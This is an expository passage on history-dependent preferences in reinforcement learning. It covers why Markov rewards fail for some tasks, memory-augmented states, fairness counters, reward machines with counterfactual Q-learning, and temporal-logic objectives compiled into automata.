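The examples with Ann and Ben use a sum of rewards, with or without a discount. A long-run average can fail for a different reason: anything that happens only finitely often doesn't affect it. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*.

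The car has two states, "road" and "station". On the road it can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it can only return to the road. Every move always succeeds. Suppose, for contradiction, that some Markov reward expresses the task, meaning that every policy with the highest average reward visits the station exactly once.

Under any of these best policies, the car spends some time on the road, goes to the station, returns and then stays on the road forever. The trip to the station and back affects only two rewards, and their share of the average goes to zero. The average reward is therefore r(stay), the reward for one step of staying on the road. A car that never visits the station also has the average reward r(stay), so its policy is also one of the best, which contradicts the assumption.

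The proof does not rely on the learner's ignorance. Even a designer who knows every transition cannot find a suitable reward.

Even with discounting, a Markov reward cannot express the task, because at least one optimal policy chooses its action from the current state alone. On the road, such a policy either always stays or always leaves, so the car visits the station either never or repeatedly. If the policy chooses at random, with the same probabilities each time the car is on the road, the number of visits is still either zero or, with probability 1, infinite. The task requires a memory of whether the car has already visited the station, which Le and colleagues supply with a reward machine, a small automaton that here counts the visits.

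### Several objectives, risk and open options

If Alice only needs a reward whose best policy is the one she wants, a Markov reward is enough for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state: she can give Bob a reward of 1 whenever he takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly. In a complicated environment, a learner will probably never find the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters too. They show that Markov rewards fail to meet this standard for most tasks of three kinds.

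Tasks with several objectives have a separate reward for each, such as one for Ann's benefit and one for Ben's. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so, a result they compare to Harsanyi's theorem about social welfare. This excludes ranking policies by how well the worse-off person does. Suppose each turn is worth 1 to the person served, and the machine tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whom to serve. Ann and Ben each expect half the turns, which is better for the worse-off person than always serving Ann or always serving Ben. Under a Markov reward, the value of the coin-tossing policy is the average of the other two policies' values, so it cannot be higher than both. The example doesn't involve memory, since the coin-tossing policy is the same at every step.

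Risk-averse tasks are the second kind. A risk-averse person may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists often describe such preferences with a curve that flattens out, such as the square root or logarithm of the return. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward produces these curves. If two Markov rewards with the same discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all trajectories the same way, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a given environment. If the possible paths in an environment branch and never rejoin, a designer who knows them all can choose a reward whose return follows any desired curve. That reward may rank trajectories wrongly in other environments.

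Risk aversion can make a choice depend on the past. Suppose a farmer maximizes the expected square root of their total undiscounted income, and can choose either a certain payment of 4 or an even chance of 10 or nothing. With no earlier income, the certain payment is worth √4 = 2 and the gamble ½·√10 ≈ 1.58, so the farmer takes the certain payment. With 100 already earned, the certain payment is worth √104 ≈ 10.20 and the gamble ½·√100 + ½·√110 ≈ 10.24, so the farmer gambles. This preference is non-Markovian if the state omits past income.

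Risk aversion and history dependence are nevertheless different things. When nothing is left to chance, the farmer prefers more money to less after any history, whereas people who want Ann and Ben to take turns reverse their ranking even when every outcome is certain. Risk aversion also need not involve the past. If the farmer's curve is 1 − e^(−αG), where G is total income and α > 0, then an earlier income of r changes the value to

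1 − e^(−α(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)·(1 − e^(−αG)).

This has the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived from memorylessness, with a reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a multiplier of e^(−αr). The farmer is risk-averse but ranks gambles the same way no matter how much they have already earned. A Markov reward with a constant discount factor cannot express this preference in general, but one with a variable multiplier can.

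The third kind, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, depends on what the learner could do rather than on what it does. Their example is the instruction that the learner should always be able to return to where it started. A jam in the pump violates this instruction only if it cannot be repaired. In any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can express the instruction by penalising the states from which there is no way back. But the designer must already know which states those are, and no single reward is right for both the pump that can be repaired and the one that cannot. The instruction depends on the present state and the transition probabilities, not on history, and a learner usually does not know those probabilities at the start.

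### Different discount rates and changing tastes

Preferences can each be Markov on their own and still require memory when they are combined. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with someone who can either work or play each day. Play gives 0.5 per day with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Work gives 0.3 per day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives:

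| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person makes the same calculation, plays again, and eventually ends up with the worst plan in the table.

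Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose a group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The group's value is then a weighted sum of the members' values, by Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose also that the group is dynamically consistent, so that it ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow.

Suppose Ann is indifferent between two plans for tomorrow but Ben is not. The group's preference between them then depends only on Ben's, so waiting a day must shrink the difference in their value by Ben's discount factor. If only Ben is indifferent, the difference must shrink by Ann's. But the group can have only one discount factor for a given state and action, so Ann's and Ben's must be equal. If people's discount factors differ and everyone's preferences count, no Markov reward can meet all these conditions.

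The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor at each step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 2.70 = 2.68, so the person goes to work as planned. This method requires one extra number per objective.

With constant discount factors, the weights depend only on how much time has passed, so nothing else about the past needs to be remembered. This is a milder dependence on history than a promise creates. If the discount factors vary with the state and action, the weights also depend on what has happened. Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct discount factor that should apply to everybody, which would remove the conflict.

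A procrastinator who gives in to play every day has changed their ranking, which is different from having a history-dependent preference. We can tell these apart by asking a person to rank the same complete histories at different times. People who want turns rank "Ann, then Ben" above "Ann, then Ann" both before and after Ann's turn. The procrastinator ranks one day of play above two on the first day, but two above one on the second. Adding memory to the reward is enough for people who want turns, because they have a single ranking of histories that the reward can represent. For the procrastinator, somebody must also decide which day's ranking should count.

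The same question arises when tastes really change. In another of Pitis's examples, the person gradually shifts over ten steps from wanting to play constantly to wanting to play only once every ten steps. If the person always follows the first day's weights, they play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standard. Pitis proposes letting the influence of earlier preferences fade. With a fading factor of 0.9 per step, the person plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.105 by the first day's standard, or 3% less.

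## Whether adding the past to the state solves the problem

Adding the last turn to the state removes the conflict between Ann and Ben, and adding yesterday's water removes the farmer's reversal. If one adds the entire past, every such problem seems to disappear. This suggests an argument that history-dependent preferences cost reinforcement learning nothing:

1. Once the state contains the whole history, any history-dependent preference is Markov.
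2. The theorems of reinforcement learning hold for any Markov decision process.
3. So the theorems hold for history-dependent preferences too, and nothing is lost.

### Making any preference Markov

The first premise is true, at least for people who satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Let the new state be the history h. If the learner takes action a and the world moves to s′, the next state is h followed by a and s′. Its probability depends only on h and a, so the transitions are Markov. The reward for a step is the increase in u, the utility derived from those axioms. It depends only on the current state and the step, so it is Markov too. Kar and colleagues similarly point out that a policy whose memory can hold every history can copy any history-dependent policy.

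Philosophers have long argued about the same move in decision theory. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest who is offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one, but takes the small one if the large slice isn't offered. This violates the principle that somebody who picks an option should still pick it when other options are removed.

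One can keep the principle by counting the slices left behind as part of each outcome. "The medium slice, leaving a larger one" and "the medium slice, leaving only a smaller one" are then different outcomes, so the two offers have no outcome in common and the guest cannot violate the principle. But nobody else who faces these offers can violate it either, and Baccelli and Mongin object that saving the principle this way is trivial.

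If the state is the whole history, the Markov property also holds trivially. Testing for history dependence requires two different histories that end in the same state. No such pair exists here, so everyone passes the test, including a person whose wishes change arbitrarily from one history to the next.

Broome, quoted by Wolfgang Schwarz, proposed a limit on redescription: two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. So a treat won in a fair toss may differ from a treat given without one, but the day of the week probably makes no difference. Schwarz objects to such limits because someone might have the preference anyway, rationally or not. Baccelli and Mongin think these rules don't solve the triviality problem, and prefer to ask what decision theory can do with the new description. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding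 question is what an agent can learn once its state is the whole history.

### Why a full history is a poor state

Some theorems still hold when the state includes the past. William Haskell's *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* shows that a person with suitable preferences over a finite number of periods can evaluate plans by working backwards from the end, with the full history as the state. But this result is about planning with known probabilities. A learner has to gather experience, and the usual guarantees assume finitely many states that the learner keeps revisiting. In a single run, each step makes the history longer, so no full history occurs twice and the learner can never return to an earlier state, even if the world itself allows it.

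With episodes of fixed length, histories can recur, but there are too many of them. Suppose a machine divides 100 turns among three people, one turn at a time, and nothing else in the world changes. The table shows how many memory states there can be after 100 turns, depending on what people care about. The last column gives the estimated number of episodes needed for learning, SAH³/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here A is 3 actions, H is 100 steps, and ε is a tolerated shortfall of 5 out of a maximum return of 100.

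| What people care about | What to remember | Memory states | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact order of turns | The whole sequence | 3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 6 × 10⁵² |
| Each person's total | Three counts | 5,151 | 600 million |
| Who had the last turn | One name | 3 | 360,000 |
| Whether Ann had the last turn | Yes or no | 2 | 240,000 |

The theorem behind the first row still holds, but its guarantee is useless. A better algorithm would not help in general. Suppose the reward is 1 for one secret sequence of 100 turns and 0 for all others. With the history as the state, this is a valid Markov decision process, but even a learner that knows everything except the secret sequence has to try about half of the 3¹⁰⁰ sequences on average to find it.

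Adding the past to the state creates a storage problem as well as a learning problem. According to *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), the number of histories grows so fast that storing a policy for all of them becomes infeasible even for small environments and moderate history lengths.

The second premise is therefore false for a single endless run, which has infinitely many states, and of no practical use for long episodes. The Markov property helps a learner because it can use what it learned on one visit to a state when it visits that state again. To keep this advantage, a designer has to include only part of the past in the state.

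### The smallest sufficient memory

A memory state summarizes the history, and the learner updates it at each step. Each state of the product process is a pair of a world state and a memory state.

Haskell derives the smallest such memory from a person's preferences. Two histories of the same length share a memory state if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same state of the world.
- The person is indifferent between having the first history and having the second, whichever plan follows.
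- Both conditions remain true after any further step that is the same for both.

The third condition makes it possible to update the memory without looking back at the history. For people who care who had the last turn, all histories that end with Ann's turn share a memory state. For people who want equal totals at the end, two histories share a memory state if each person has as many turns in one as in the other.

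Haskell proves that any other memory that gives the right evaluations and can be updated step by step must distinguish at least as much as the reduced state. If the available choices depend only on the reduced state, a policy that is optimal in the reduced process is also optimal among all policies that use the full history. If a past event doesn't matter to people but limits what they can do, the memory has to include it. Haskell's results cover a finite number of periods and leave the infinite case open.

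This is the smallest memory needed to evaluate histories, but choosing a plan may require less memory. For example, the farmer would choose the same plan whether or not last year's crop was lost. The second condition still assigns the two histories separate memory states, because the farmer is less happy after the loss.

A single number can sometimes replace the history. For the farmer who maximises the expected square root of total income, that number is the income so far. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves more generally that, for risk-sensitive goals that depend on the total reward, the current state and the running total of reward can replace the history.

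Totals are not enough if the order matters. When Ann and Ben have each had one turn, the totals are the same whoever went first, but who should go next depends on the order. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a class of problems in which the visible state is Markov but the reward also depends on a hidden condition, which every visible step rearranges in a fixed way. In a shell game, for example, if the ball is under the left cup and the dealer swaps left with middle, then middle with right, the ball ends up on the right. If the dealer makes the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in the middle. Counting swaps therefore fails, but a player who saw where the ball started needs only three memory states, one for each position, however long the game lasts.

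Zhang and colleagues find the smallest memory by sorting the hidden conditions into groups:

1. For each visible state, put two hidden conditions in the same group if every action gives the same reward in both.
2. Split any group whose members end up in different groups after the same visible step.
3. Repeat the second step until no group splits.

In one test problem, the method reduced 216 states to 25 without changing any reward, transition or optimal value. But it needs a full description of the problem. A learner without one has to learn from data what to remember about the past, and Zhang and colleagues prove that passively recorded data are not always enough.

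### Counting who got what

Fairness over time often requires remembering totals. Alamdari and colleagues prove when a finite memory can track how well each party has done. The measure must take only finitely many values, and a finite automaton must be able to compute the current value by reading the history one step at a time. An unbounded count fails this test. Counts are still usable if the process stops after a known number of steps, but a learner then has to cover many possibilities, such as the 5,151 in the table.

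Their algorithm FairQCM ("Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories") lets the learner use each real experience many times. Suppose three customers of a doughnut shop have had 4, 3 and 3 doughnuts, and the server gives the next one to the first customer. The learner observes who comes to the counter next and updates its estimate for the counts 4, 3, 3. It can also work out what would have happened if the counts had been 5, 4, 4. The same people would have come to the counter, the new counts would have been 6, 4, 4, and the fairness rule determines the reward. The learner then updates its estimate for that case too.

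This works because past doughnuts affect the fairness of the next one but not who comes to the shop. The learner must also know how the memory changes and how to score fairness, so the method would not help it find the secret order of turns. Alamdari and colleagues add that the learner should choose the imagined counts before it sees the outcome. If it imagined extra cases only after winning a lottery, for example, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

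FairQCM provably converges to the optimal policy if real and imagined experiences together update every action in every state of the product process infinitely often, with suitable learning rates. This is convergence in the limit, so it doesn't establish how much experience the learner will need.

In their main experiment, a simulated shop bakes 100 doughnuts per episode for five customers, each at the counter 80% of the time. A doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. Fairness is the sum over customers of log(doughnuts received + 1), which rewards an even distribution. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, a neural-network version of FairQCM, with up to 32 imagined experiences per step, scored higher on average than a learner with the same memory that used only real experience. But FairQCM also trained on batches of 2,048 experiences instead of 64, so the comparison does not isolate the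 effect of imagining different pasts. A recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember, scored lower than FairQCM but higher than some of the learners with hand-made memories.

One of those hand-made memories stored only how many more doughnuts each customer had than the customer with the fewest. This loses information needed to compute the fairness score. For example, the counts 1, 0, 0 and 11, 10, 10 are stored identically, but giving the second customer a doughnut raises the score by log 2 ≈ 0.69 in the first case and by log(12/11) ≈ 0.09 in the second.

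In a second experiment, on bank loans, the score was the gap between the numbers of loans given to two groups, so the learner only had to remember that gap from past loans. FairQCM used this smaller memory and again performed best. A designer therefore has to decide exactly what counts as fair before choosing what the learner remembers.

### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a different way to keep the memory from growing. Instead of a plain total, the learner stores a discounted total Z for each person. If u is what the person receives in the current step, the update is

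new Z = γₚ · old Z + u,

where the factor γₚ is between 0 and 1. Their reason is partly psychological: studies suggest that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily.

If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, Z never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ). With γₚ = 0.9 the limit is 10, while a plain total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. Rounded to the nearest tenth, Z takes about 100 values per person, compared with about 100,000 for the plain total. But even a bounded memory can still be too large for a table, since 100 values for each of ten people make 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations.

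The factor also determines how quickly the past loses influence. With γₚ = 0.9, the weight of a turn halves in about 7 steps, and with 0.99 in about 69.

Kumar and Yeoh illustrate the effect with Alice, who is alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. Suppose she gets all ten turns, and after that each turn goes to whoever has the lower total. With plain totals, Bob gets the next ten turns, which may be unfair to Alice, since nobody else was there to share with. With totals discounted by γₚ = 0.9 per step, Alice's is about 6.5 when Bob arrives. After five turns for Bob, his total is 4.1 and hers has fallen to 3.8, so she gets the next one. They alternate from then on, and Alice stays five or six turns ahead.

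Many people would accept this if Bob had arrived late. If Alice had locked him out, they might want him to get all ten turns back, but the discounted totals are the same in both cases. After 50 steps in which neither gets anything, Alice's ten turns count for 0.03 of a turn. Someone who benefits from an injustice could therefore keep most of the advantage by waiting.

In return, discounting the totals makes learning easier. Kumar and Yeoh trained neural networks for a million steps to give two items per step to two of ten people. Two of the ten always had high needs, so a network trained only for efficiency would have favoured them every time. With plain totals, the networks learned to be fair in episodes of up to 500 steps, but in episodes of 10,000 steps they did no better than networks without memory. Networks with discounted totals kept inequality low at that length too. The best discount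 factor depended on the measure of fairness. A factor of 0.9 was enough for a measure based on everybody's total, but a measure based only on the worst-off person required 0.99.

Kumar and Yeoh blame the growing number of states for the failure of plain totals, but their experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that the networks had to handle larger and larger input numbers. They also did not test a memory that stores differences, like the one for bank loans. Differences stay small without discounting as long as the allocation is roughly fair, and an old injustice stays on record until somebody makes up for it.

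Recording an old event sometimes takes very little memory. For the robot that promised to stay out of the second room, a single bit records whether it has ever broken its promise, however much time passes. The robot needs more memory if people want to forgive a broken promise after exactly 365 days. It then has to count the days since it last broke one, which takes 366 memory states instead of two.

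## Reward machines and temporal logic

A reward machine is a finite automaton with a rule for reward. It has finitely many internal states, which act as a small memory, like the bit that records the robot's broken promise, and a fixed rule for moving between them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that somebody has to program a learner's reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program from the learner. A learner that can read the program knows, for example, that bringing somebody a coffee has two stages, and it can use this to learn faster.

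### Two example machines

The machine itself has four parts, and a fifth connects it to a particular world:

- a finite set of memory states;
- a start state;
- an update rule, which gives the next memory state from the current one and the events of the present step;
- a reward rule, which gives the reward for the step;
- a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which lists the events that occur when action a leads from state s to state s′.

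The simplest reward rule assigns one number to each combination of memory state and set of events. The general version assigns a Markov reward function to each memory state, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses.

The machine for taking turns remembers who had the last turn:

| Memory state | Event | Reward | New memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | Ann's turn | 0 | Ann |
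| Nobody yet | Ben's turn | 0 | Ben |
| Ann | Ann's turn | 0 | Ann |
| Ann | Ben's turn | 1 | Ben |
| Ben | Ann's turn | 1 | Ann |
| Ben | Ben's turn | 0 | Ben |

The order Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben earns 3, and Ann, Ann, Ben, Ben earns 1. A Markov reward gives every turn for Ben the same value, but the machine gives it 1 if the previous turn was for Ann and 0 if the previous turn was for Ben.

Suppose all the work is in the first room and the robot has promised to stay out of the second. People prefer the robot to work alone until it breaks the promise. After that, they want somebody to supervise it, even though supervision slows the work down.

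| Memory state | Event | Reward | New memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Works alone | 1 | Kept |
| Kept | Works under supervision | 0.5 | Kept |
| Kept | Enters the second room | −10 | Broken |
| Broken | Works alone | 0 | Broken |
| Broken | Works under supervision | 0.5 | Broken |
| Broken | Enters the second room | −10 | Broken |

Going back to the first room earns nothing and leaves the memory unchanged. No event leads from "broken" to "kept".

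### Q-learning on the product process

In the product process, whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of a world state and a memory state, the world moves as before and the memory follows the update rule:

P(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the events L(s, a, s′) take u to u′, and 0 otherwise.

Two rooms and two memory states make four pairs. A robot that starts in the first room can reach only three of them, because it cannot be in the second room without having broken its promise. The product process has a Markov reward, and Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every policy earns the same expected discounted return in it as in the original task. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) points out that, for discounted reward, the best policy needs to depend only on the current pair.

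With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's best option while the promise is kept is to work alone forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. After it breaks the promise, its best option is to work under supervision forever, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it is in the second room, it should first go back, which is worth 0.9 · 5 = 4.5. Entering the second room for the first time is therefore worth −10 + 0.9 · 4.5 = −5.95, compared with 10 for keeping the promise.

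A learner that doesn't know the effects of its actions can estimate these values by Q-learning, with a number q(s, u, a) for every pair and action. After each step it moves the number part of the way towards a target, by a fraction α called the learning rate:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α · [r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Suppose α = ½ and the robot, with its promise still intact, enters the second room for the first time. Its estimate for this action is 0, and its best estimate for the second room with a broken promise is 4. The target is −10 + 0.9 · 4 = −6.4, so the new estimate is 0 + ½ · (−6.4 − 0) = −3.2. Only the memory state in the table distinguishes this from ordinary Q-learning.

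### One step, several lessons

Ordinary Q-learning on the product process updates a single number per step. Toro Icarte and colleagues noticed that a learner with access to the machine can do more. When the robot works alone with its promise kept, the machine also determines the reward and next memory state that the same step would have produced if the promise had been broken. Suppose the best estimate for the first room is 6 with the promise kept and 4 with it broken. Then one step of working alone gives two updates:

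| Memory state | Reward | Target | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (real) | 1 | 1 + 0.9 · 6 = 6.4 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Broken (imagined) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 · 4 = 3.6 | 2 | 2.8 |

If the robot also sometimes tries supervised work, and its estimates start at zero, it can learn, without ever breaking a promise, that supervision is the better choice after breaking one. FairQCM, the algorithm that learned to share out doughnuts, uses hypothetical counts in the same way.

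As in the doughnut example, the memory state must not affect the world's transitions. If people lock the second room after the robot has been in it, an imagined step through the door is wrong unless the world state includes the lock.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with these counterfactual experiences converges to an optimal policy. The proof is short: an imagined experience has the correct probability because P(s′ | s, a) is the same for every memory state, so the classical proof for Q-learning applies. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, spell out the conditions for a closely related algorithm:

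- the rewards are bounded;
- the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- the learning rates α₁, α₂, … are at least 0 and less than 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

Learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition, but a constant rate does not. Because each real step updates all memory states, the robot only has to repeat every action in every state of the world, not in every pair of world state and memory state. This helps with a memory state such as "kept", which the robot cannot return to within a run. As with FairQCM, convergence is guaranteed only in the limit.

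The original experiments first used an office on a grid, where a learner had to fetch coffee and mail without stepping on decorations. Over 60 runs, the learner with counterfactual experiences learned four such tasks much faster than plain Q-learning on the product process. The gap was larger on ten tasks in a grid world modelled on Minecraft.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried splitting each task into subtasks, one for each transition between memory states, and learning them separately. This method often improved faster at first but settled on worse policies. For example, it fetched coffee from the nearest machine even if another was better placed for the rest of the trip.

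Each of the two methods did better on one of two tasks with a simulated cheetah-like robot. In the first task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, for a reward of 1,000 per lap. The learner with counterfactual experiences completed nine laps on average. The learner with subtasks completed about six, because it ran at full speed to each point and overshot. A learner with only real experience was no better than random after 30 million steps. In the second task, the robot had to reach a distant point by way of several others, and the only large reward came at the end. The learner with subtasks did best, while the learner with counterfactual experiences was unreliable because those experiences, like its real ones, rarely included the final reward.

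The learner can also use the machine to add small rewards for progress. Let Φ be any function of the memory state that is zero once the task has ended. Adding γ·Φ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for each step does not change which policies are best. In the coffee task, with a reward of 1 for delivery and γ = 0.9, Toro Icarte and colleagues set Φ to −0.9 before the learner has the coffee and to −1 afterwards. A step without progress then earns 0.09 in the first stage and 0.1 in the second. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode and, if the learner has no coffee yet, earns 0.9. Wandering forever without coffee is also worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. The change adds 0.9 to the value of every policy, so it preserves their order and does not favor doing damage. The added rewards sped up Q-learning in the grid worlds but did not help in the continuous ones.

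### Chance, raw measurements and plain language

In a probabilistic reward machine, the next memory state can depend on chance. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) proves regret bounds for these reward machines and gives the example of a robot that does laundry. The washing machine starts with probability 0.95 if the robot has fetched an access card, and 0.01 if it hasn't.

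Randomness can also reduce the number of memory states needed. Forgiving a broken promise after exactly 365 days takes 366 states, but a probabilistic machine that moves from "broken" to "kept" with probability 1/365 each day needs only two, and forgiveness takes 365 days on average. The delay would vary widely, with about 8% of broken promises forgiven within 30 days and 37% still counting against the robot after a year.

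The labelling function causes more trouble in practice, because somebody has to write one for every new environment. Krug and Neider remove the need for one with symbolic reward machines, in which each arrow between memory states carries a condition on the raw state of the world. For example, if the door to the second room is at position x = 5, the arrow from "kept" to "broken" could carry the condition x > 5. The conditions on the arrows leaving a memory state must not overlap and must together cover every case. In their experiments, learning with symbolic machines supplied in advance gave the same results as learning with ordinary ones.

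A designer may not have to write the machine by hand either. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to turn a plain-language task description into a reward machine. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the machine and adds a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to label the events in each image. Its twelve tasks include visiting objects in a given order of colours while avoiding triangles, and using a robot arm to close and lock a drawer and a window.

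Over ten attempts per task, 114 of the 120 generated machines were equivalent to an expert's, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct. Parac and colleagues trained policies with the experts' machines rather than the generated ones, so the success rates measure the labelling but not the whole process from description to behaviour. On every task, these policies beat three methods that didn't use reward machines. In one task, where the learner had to visit six objects on a grid in a certain order of colours, they succeeded 98% of the time, and the other methods almost never did.

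Labelling errors are particularly harmful if the memory is permanent. Suppose a camera wrongly reports that the robot is in the second room in 2% of steps. After 100 steps, the machine has recorded an innocent robot as a promise-breaker with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. Parac and colleagues therefore track a probability for each memory state. If the robot really enters in one step out of 1,000 and the camera never misses it, then after a first alarm the probability of a broken promise is only

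0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 · 0.02) ≈ 5%.

With 2% of the labels deliberately flipped, this method succeeded 79% and 85% of the time on two grid tasks, compared with 55% and 70% for a learner that treated every label as correct. It can't compensate for frequent labeling errors. The vision model often misjudged whether the drawer and window were closed, and the success rate for closing and locking them was 53%, compared with 97% with correct labels.

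### Formulas about whole runs

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes which runs count as successes and leaves the reward out. Computer scientists first used it to specify the behaviour of systems they wanted to verify. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, build formulas from statements about a single step, such as "the pump is running", the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and four temporal operators:

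| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | Next | φ is true at the next step |
| G φ | Always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| F φ | Eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | Until | ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that |

Formulas apply to infinite runs. The suffix w[j:] is the part of a run w from step j onwards. A run w satisfies φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") exactly when there is some j ≥ 0 such that w[j:] satisfies ψ and w[k:] satisfies φ for every k < j. "Eventually φ" is short for "true U φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". The formula φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ".

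Three kinds of history-dependent wishes look like this:

- A promise: G(promise → F delivery). Whenever the robot promises a delivery, it makes one sooner or later.
- A recurring duty: G F service. The farmer services the pump again and again, without end.
- An irreversible ban: G(ban → G ¬enter). Once somebody has banned the robot from a room, it never enters that room again.

A formula can easily mean something slightly different from what the writer intended. The correct translation of "Stay out until you have permission" is (G ¬enter) ∨ (¬enter U permission). The more obvious translation, ¬enter U permission, also requires that permission eventually comes, so a robot that never receives permission and stays out forever violates it.

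If chance plays a part, a policy satisfies a formula only with some probability. This satisfaction probability takes the place of the expected return:

V(π) = P(w satisfies φ), where w is the run that policy π produces.

For the pump that nobody can repair, always running it slowly satisfies the formula G running with probability 1. Running it fast once and slowly afterwards satisfies the formula with probability ½, and always running it fast satisfies it with probability 0. For the pump that can be repaired, always running it fast still satisfies G running with probability 0, but it satisfies G F running with probability 1 because each jam lasts only one step.

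Yang and colleagues use a classification of formulas by what a finite record of a run can settle:

| Class | Example | What a finite record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | a ∧ X a | Success or failure, by a fixed step |
| Guarantee | F a | Success, but not always failure |
| Safety | G a | Failure, but not always success |
| Recurrence | G F a | In general, neither |
| Persistence | F G a | In general, neither |

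The finitary formulas are exactly those in both the guarantee and safety classes. Yang and colleagues prove that only finitary formulas have PAC guarantees in every environment.

The irreversible ban is a safety formula, because a single forbidden entry proves a violation. The promise of a delivery belongs to the recurrence class. However long the customer has waited, the delivery may still come, so no finite record can prove that the robot has broken its word. Most people would want a deadline. With a deadline of two steps the formula becomes

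G(promise → (delivery ∨ X delivery ∨ X X delivery)),

which is a safety formula. Long deadlines make for clumsy formulas, though. Yang and colleagues note that "a holds for 100 steps" already takes 100 terms.

### From a formula to an automaton

A learner cannot wait for the end of an infinite run to see whether it has satisfied a formula, so it needs a memory of its progress, which an automaton can provide. One way to build the automaton is to work out after every step what remains to be satisfied. For the formula G ¬enter, a step without an entry leaves the same formula, while an entry leaves a formula that can never be true. The automaton therefore has two states, which are the "kept" and "broken" states of the promise machine.

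*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses a translation of this kind. In its example, a robot must visit a red zone at some point and eventually stay in a yellow zone forever, written F red ∧ F G yellow. Once the robot has visited the red zone, only F G yellow remains to be satisfied. The program computes each state of the automaton only when the robot reaches it, so it can start a new task without first building the whole automaton.

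The recurring duty, G F service, still has to be satisfied after every step, whether or not the farmer has serviced the pump. The automaton therefore tracks a second formula, F service. When the farmer services the pump, this formula becomes true, and the automaton gives a signal and starts again with F service. A run satisfies G F service exactly when it produces infinitely many signals. An automaton that accepts a run exactly when it passes through accepting states infinitely often is a Büchi automaton.

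A formula such as F G yellow, which requires the robot to eventually stay in the yellow zone for good, raises another difficulty because nothing in the run shows when that final stay has begun. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton handles this by starting in a part without accepting states and allowing one jump into a second part, where it only checks that every further step is yellow. In the product process, the jump becomes an extra action, which the learner should take once it can keep the robot in the yellow zone. Abate and colleagues point out that, with suitable translations, adding this action does not make the best policy any worse.

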